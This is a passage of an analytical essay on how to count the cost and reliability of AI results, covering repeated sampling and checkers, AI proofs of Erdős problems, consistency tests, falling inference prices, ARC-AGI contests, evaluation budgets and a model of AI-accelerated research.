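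Wang and colleagues side with those who think training adds abilities. They trained models only on single steps of invented kinds of algebra, then tested them on problems that needed two to five steps. A model's success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes all five steps on 0.24% of its tries (0.3^5). If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it completes all five on 17% of its tries.

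They call a problem beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, and within its ability if the rate is at least 12.5%. The lower limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 tries without a success, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 128. The upper limit corresponds to an average of one success in eight tries. By these limits, the training gave the model an ability it had lacked.

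But the limits depend on how many tries we choose to allow. The system that solved 92% of problems with 250 tries would count as unable to solve them, because only 1% of its tries succeed. The untrained algebra model, at 0.24%, would solve a five-step problem 91% of the time if it had 1,000 tries and someone to pick out the right answer. The trained model needs 13 tries to do as well. Someone who can run 1,000 tries would say that training cut the number needed by a factor of about 75, while someone who can run only 20 would say that it gave the model a new ability.

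The distinction matters less for longer problems. An untrained model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 29 billion tries on average to complete 20 steps, while a trained model that gets each step right 70% of the time would need about 1,250. Nobody is likely to pay for 29 billion tries, so it would be misleading to say that the untrained model could already solve the problem.

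### What the checker contributes

These calculations assume that something can recognise a right answer. If a checker can test each step as well as the final result, the untrained algebra model can repeat each step until it gets it right. That takes 3.3 tries per step on average, so the model can finish all 20 steps in about 67 tries instead of 29 billion. Nearly all the improvement comes from checking earlier, since the model is the same.

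Without a checker, the system has to choose among its own answers. If it is right 1% of the time, 250 tries will produce two or three right answers and more than 240 wrong ones, and an answer picked at random will still be right only 1% of the time. Suppose the system has a judge that accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. About five wrong answers will get through, so roughly a third of the accepted answers will be right. Choosing a right answer is a separate skill from producing one. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Brown and colleagues found that voting and similar methods stopped improving after several hundred samples, although the samples continued to include more right answers.

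A benchmark score can hide this problem. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark supplied the tests that identified successful software fixes, but a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. If nobody can tell which of the 250 fixes works, the 56% figure overstates what the model can do for that programmer.

In mathematics, a confident proof can be wrong. First Proof gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet posted. In its first round, according to The Sociable, models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish without experts whether such proofs are correct. In the second round, thirty referees read 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least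 one passing proof. That result overstates what someone with only one of those systems and no referees would have had.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, removes most of this difficulty. Once a proof passes, it doesn't matter how many others failed. But every step has to be written in Lean, which can make a proof much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because it relied on a result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes the translation.

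More attempts also require a more accurate checker. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, the chance that it accepts at least one is under 3% after 250 wrong answers and 95% after 30,000. These figures are the same as the blind guesser's, because a wrong answer that gets past a faulty checker is also a success by luck.

### Five Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, from minor puzzles to questions that became central to whole fields. In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered especially interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used these to test five models. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. AI companies' announcements had given "a numerator without a denominator",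 so Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to report every failure.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then tried Astra again, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
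| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections of members have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has *n* members, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that no fixed fraction works for every set.

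It first did so during the official test, but that attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it doesn't count towards the score. Astra could go over the limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's price, and the testing software calculated costs at an older model's rate, which was about half as high. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored three out of 68 instead of two.

The best evidence that Astra wasn't just lucky is that it solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts. On an initial look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. People consider an archer skilled if she keeps hitting the target, and a model that keeps reaching a result, sometimes by different routes, meets the same kind of standard.

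### What did a solution cost?

Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The 14 successful ones cost about $4,600, or 2% of that. One could therefore say either that Astra solves a famous open problem for a few hundred dollars or that it needed $44,000 for each problem it solved.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Proving problem 126 costs Astra $211, the average for its four proofs, because no attempts failed. For problem 548, the total should include the two failed attempts. If each cost about $550, as failed attempts in the official test did, the proof cost nearly $1,500 rather than $363. It probably cost more, since the extra attempts often had larger budgets.

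The failures on other problems also matter to someone with a new problem of this kind, because nobody knows in advance whether it will be like problem 126 or like one of the 63 that Astra never solved. Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 limit by the 3% success rate and get about $10,000 per solution. I'd treat that as the best single price for the ability to solve problems like those on Bloom's list, although it is based on only two successes. The $44,000 figure includes repeated attempts at problems Astra had already solved, which a customer would have no reason to buy.

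The 172 failures on 56 of the unsolved problems are weaker evidence of inability than they look, because they average only about three attempts per problem. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt fails all three 30% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large set of proofs that OpenAI published earlier that month.

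*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each problem without a result took as much computing, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000.

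OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it announced solutions to ten problems and a computing cost of around $2,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that this left out failed attempts and problems the model tried but didn't solve. Part of the missing cost is what OpenAI spent finding out which problems its model could solve. Once that is public, others can try their own models on the same problems without paying for the search.

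### How do people's failures count?

Mathematicians fail most of the time too. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. The proof had a gap, which he took another year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. Nobody concludes from this that Wiles lacked the ability to prove the theorem. But his university paid his salary throughout, so the failures did add to the cost of the proof.

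It seems right to treat Astra the same way. Its failed attempts don't make its proof of problem 548 less of an achievement, but their cost should be counted. It would be unfair to compare the $363 cost of the successful run with several years of a mathematician's salary, or the whole $220,000 with a mathematician's pay for the afternoon when they found the decisive step.

People also leave most of their failures out of journal articles. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI successes are announced and failures are not, and points out that human authors can help readers by describing their false starts. A person who fails usually learns something and may teach it to students, whereas a model that starts afresh on each attempt learns nothing from the previous ones. Its failures are useful to others only if its developer publishes them.

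*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an advisory group of mathematicians, recommends that AI companies give the time and estimated cost of each result. It also recommends that companies releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems and report how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

### Right every time

One success is enough for a proof, because everyone can use it from then on, but a system that reads prescriptions has to get each one right, because a pharmacist can't discard its errors after patients have taken the medicine. The relevant measure for such work is *p*^*k*, the chance that *k* independent tries all succeed when each has probability *p* of success. A system that is right on 97% of tries gets 16 in a row right only 61% of the time.

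*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of consistency. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for most people and come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

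The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

The 86% is well above the 61% that the formula gives, because the models' mistakes weren't spread evenly. About half of the shortfall, averaged across all the models, came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where trying again doesn't help. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8% with one try to 97.9% with four. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though they rarely had trouble with the other three.

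A user who saw only one of the other three variants would think those models could do the task, but a user who saw only the fourth would think they couldn't. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, so a missing general ability doesn't explain most of the mistakes. But someone who relies on the model may not care whether it lacks an ability or has one that fails unpredictably.

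People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The comparison is rough because the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved and chose questions that earlier models got wrong. Each person answered each question only once, so the study can't show how many people would be right in 16 out of 16 tries.

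More computation can make a model more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict measure rose from 35.3% at low reasoning effort to 67.6% at maximum effort, although at both settings it nearly always got at least one answer in a group right. The benefit depended heavily on the task. High effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what was in a picture.

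## Does expensive success become cheap success?

Defenders of costly AI results can concede that the results are too expensive to be useful now but argue that the price will fall. In their view, a first success, however expensive, shows that a system of that kind can do the task, and later systems will do it for less. Chollet and colleagues make a similar point in their report on the 2025 ARC contest. They write that many problems AI could automate would still cost more to automate than society is willing to pay, and that better engineering will make more of them affordable.

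If they are right, anyone who dismisses a result because of its price may have to reconsider within a year or two. That depends on how fast prices fall and whether they fall for hard tasks as well as the ones researchers usually measure.

### How fast do prices fall?

The usual method is to fix a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. The questions have four options, so this was only eight points above guessing. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12 per million tokens. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, and Epoch AI's fitted trend gives 40-fold. Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a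 year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would continue.

The price per token can mislead when newer models write more. A model whose tokens cost a tenth as much, but which needs twenty times as many, is twice as expensive to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted

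log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The last coefficient, β₂, gives the yearly change in price for an unchanged score. If it were −2, the price would fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

They found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, though they had only 21 data points for programming. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the falls were a little over half as large. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

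| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du | Price per token in each tier of models | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |

The last row comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. The yearly figures for each tier are low partly because a buyer who only needs last year's score can move down to a cheaper tier.

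Newer models can also cost less to run because they use fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about another Epoch AI analysis, gives an example from university-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. The saving in money would be smaller if GPT-5.2's tokens cost more than o4-mini's.

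### Hardware, algorithms and profit margins

Prices can fall because hardware improves, algorithms improve or sellers accept less profit. Accepting less profit doesn't make a system more efficient, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the three causes.

They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Suppose the price of reaching a certain score falls 6-fold in a year for models that only their developers control, and 4.2-fold for open-weight models. Suppose also that the hardware for a given amount of computation becomes 1.4 times cheaper. Shrinking profits then account for a factor of 6 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.4, and better algorithms for 4.2 ÷ 1.4, or 3.

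Their real estimate for algorithms was also about 3-fold a year, but it is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives it as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. "Algorithms" here covers everything the other two factors don't explain, including better training data. The estimate is too high if sellers of open-weight models also cut their profits during the period.

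### What did o3's score cost a year later?

The o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a revised price of $4,560 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times less. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the price would have fallen to between $456 and $912.

The size of the saving depends heavily on the starting point, however. The preview's lower setting had already scored 75.7% for $26. Compared with that setting, the price only roughly halved, although the score rose by 15 points. Much of the 390-fold saving therefore came from abandoning a method that used more than a thousand samples to gain its last 12 points.

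Lower scores became far cheaper to achieve. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq reported more than 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent a puzzle, using an openly available model. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a program that scores 20% by training a tiny network on each puzzle separately, with no other training data. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. By comparison, the coal use of steam pumps took 120 years to fall about fifteenfold.

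### The same computer, a year apart

ARC Prize's yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2 gives a cleaner comparison, because every entry runs on the same kind of computer. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives the limit as 240 hidden puzzles in at most twelve hours, with four graphics processors and no internet access. The best private score under that limit in 2025 was 24.03%, and the computing cost was $0.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed the contest's target of 85%.

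Between the two contests, other systems got high scores on ARC-AGI-2 at much higher prices.

| When | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
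| Mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a specialised harness | 87.8% | $3.98 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | About $0.20, if it used the full twelve hours |

The February figures come from Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The mid-2026 figure comes from *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which used the public puzzles. In ten months, the cost of scoring at least 73% fell nearly 200-fold, from $38.99 to about $0.20.

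The contest's limit stayed the same, so neither cheaper hardware nor lower profits can explain the rise from 24% to 91%. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that newer models can explain it. They retrained and rescheduled a small model from the 2025 winners, but it still averaged only 33% on the hidden puzzles. They did better with newer open-weight models from the Qwen family.

One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, first scored 26.81%. On the contest's computer it could write about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each grid it had to complete. That was enough for one long attempt at every grid but not for two. Nguyen and Trinh had the model make one long attempt at every grid before it made a second at any, and write a program to check its rule against the examples. With these changes and some further training, it scored 44.03%, slightly above the 42.36% that ARC Prize had measured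 for the original model with no time limit. Most of the improvement came from how they ran the model.

A larger Qwen model needed too much memory to work on many puzzles at once. Some of its parameters are divided into many groups, called "experts", and it uses only a few of these groups for each token. Nguyen and Trinh deleted about 40% of the experts and saved memory in other ways, which left room for 3.6 times as much working text. The model then scored 56.67%. Frieder compressed the same model in a similar way and reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

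In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI needed only engineering to score high on ARC-AGI-2, but that efficiency still needed fundamental science and new ideas. Their view of efficiency now looks too pessimistic, at least for this contest. Frieder attributes his result to many separate design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

The 20 cents doesn't include the cost of training the Qwen models, or the work of the 8,466 teams that made 98,208 submissions to the year's two contests. It covers only solving one more puzzle after other people have done all that. For a new user this is the relevant cost, because the winning programs are free to download.

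Some cheap entries also needed little training. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, close to the score that won third place in 2025, and cost $0.000035 per puzzle.

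### Rising bills at the frontier

The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best score rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Suppose the best score costs $100 today. Next year the same score might cost $10 to $20, but the new best score would cost $300 to $1,800. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

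Long tasks can be especially expensive. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a model that, as Tadepalli describes it, has a constant chance of failing for each unit of time that the task would take a person. Suppose an AI agent has an even chance of finishing a one-hour task. Its chance of finishing a task of *n* hours is then 1 in 2^*n*. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to *n*, and the agent starts again after each failure, a success costs on average

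*n* × 2^*n*

times as much as one hour's work. That is 2 for a one-hour task and 10,240 for a ten-hour task. If prices fall tenfold, the money that used to buy one success at a one-hour task now buys one at a task of just under three hours.

Making an agent more reliable lowers the cost of success much more than cheaper computing does. If the agent had a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, a success would cost 20 units instead of 10,240, even if the price of computing stayed the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete 50% of the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 14 months. Long tasks may well become affordable, mostly because models improve rather than because tokens get cheaper.

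Falling prices hardly help a method like repeated addition. Even if computing became ten times cheaper every year, the method could handle numbers only one digit longer each year for the same money.

Studies of falling prices also have a selection effect. They can track the price of reaching a score only after some model has reached it, so a task that no AI system can do at any price never appears in the data. They mostly use tests that developers were trying to beat. Cheap models may also have trained on questions similar to those in the tests, and *Think Through a Bottleneck* warns that this could affect every system it compares on the public ARC puzzles.

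Success can become cheap on one set of puzzles while remaining expensive and unreliable on harder ones in the same format. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle, but only 54.2% on the newer ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 a puzzle. Success on ARC-AGI-2 became cheap within the year, but only after thousands of teams had worked on it.

### Whose budget?

Suppose an AI system can find a serious flaw in a company's software using $20,000 of computing, and a specialist would charge $6,000 for the same work. The company should hire the specialist. It should also include the cost of checking the system's answers, which could make the system a poor choice even if its computing cost less than the specialist.

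A safety evaluator assessing whether the system could help criminals can't use the same reason to dismiss it. A gang that expects to make $500,000 from the flaw could easily afford $20,000, and might not know a specialist willing to help. The evaluator should therefore choose a budget based on what a determined user could pay, even if no sensible employer would pay that much.

A forecaster wants to know when the answer will change. If a task costs *C*, the buyer can pay *B* and prices fall by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is

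ln(*C* / *B*) ÷ ln *f*

If prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the system's cost would drop to the specialist's fee in six to nine months. At 1.7-fold a year, the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the science questions, it would take more than two years.

A safety evaluator may need this calculation too, because people will use a model long after its evaluation. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold in a year, $10,000 will buy as much next year as $50,000 to $100,000 buys now. An evaluator whose conclusion has to hold for a year against users with $10,000 should therefore probably spend at least $50,000 to $100,000 on the test. Even if the model fails that test, the result isn't completely reassuring, because next year's users may have a better model that can solve problems today's model can't solve in any number of attempts.

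### How do evaluators choose and report budgets?

Public evaluations in 2025 and 2026 used several kinds of limit. ARC Prize's contest fixes the hardware and the number of hours it can run, which makes results from different years easy to compare. Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems set a limit in dollars. That is easier for a buyer to interpret, but the amount of computation it buys changes whenever a developer changes its prices.

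ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for the same model at different levels of reasoning. Readers can see roughly how much a model gains from a larger budget, and can ignore the cost if it doesn't matter for their purpose. According to the page, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit seems to date from the earlier tests, since ARC Prize has published a run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that cost about $26,000.

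Testing at several settings is more informative than testing at one because models often use many more tokens than a task needs. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to think for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. An evaluator who ran only Deep Think would have overestimated the reasoning needed by a factor of more than 1,400.

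Gundlach and colleagues recommend that all evaluators publish what their tests cost to run. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more spending on the test.

### Capability and efficiency in AI research

Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, treats capability and efficiency as separate quantities because they limit progress in different ways. It examines whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress, even with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. Forecasters call this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

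Earlier models of this process combined all research work into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the field's most accomplished researchers. His model instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing.

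Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI work measured in researchers, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Total research output can't exceed either of these limits:

*L* + *X*  and  *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli's main estimate of it is 0.61. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI can do half the tasks. However cheap the AI becomes, the laboratory can produce at most as much as about 590 researchers would without AI, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can instead do 99% of the tasks, but the available computers supply only as much work as 20 researchers, the limit is the output of 120 researchers.

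Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort at least doubles both efficiency and the second limit. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, which is barely enough, and the second limit by about 11. When he varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He doesn't treat the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor. The estimates in his sources for the yearly improvement in efficiency range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold, and this range contributes more to the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

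Tadepalli uses "capability" and "efficiency" in a special sense. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, most people would say it has become more capable, but he calls it more efficient. He also assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which is a considerable simplification given how unevenly models fail on easy questions.
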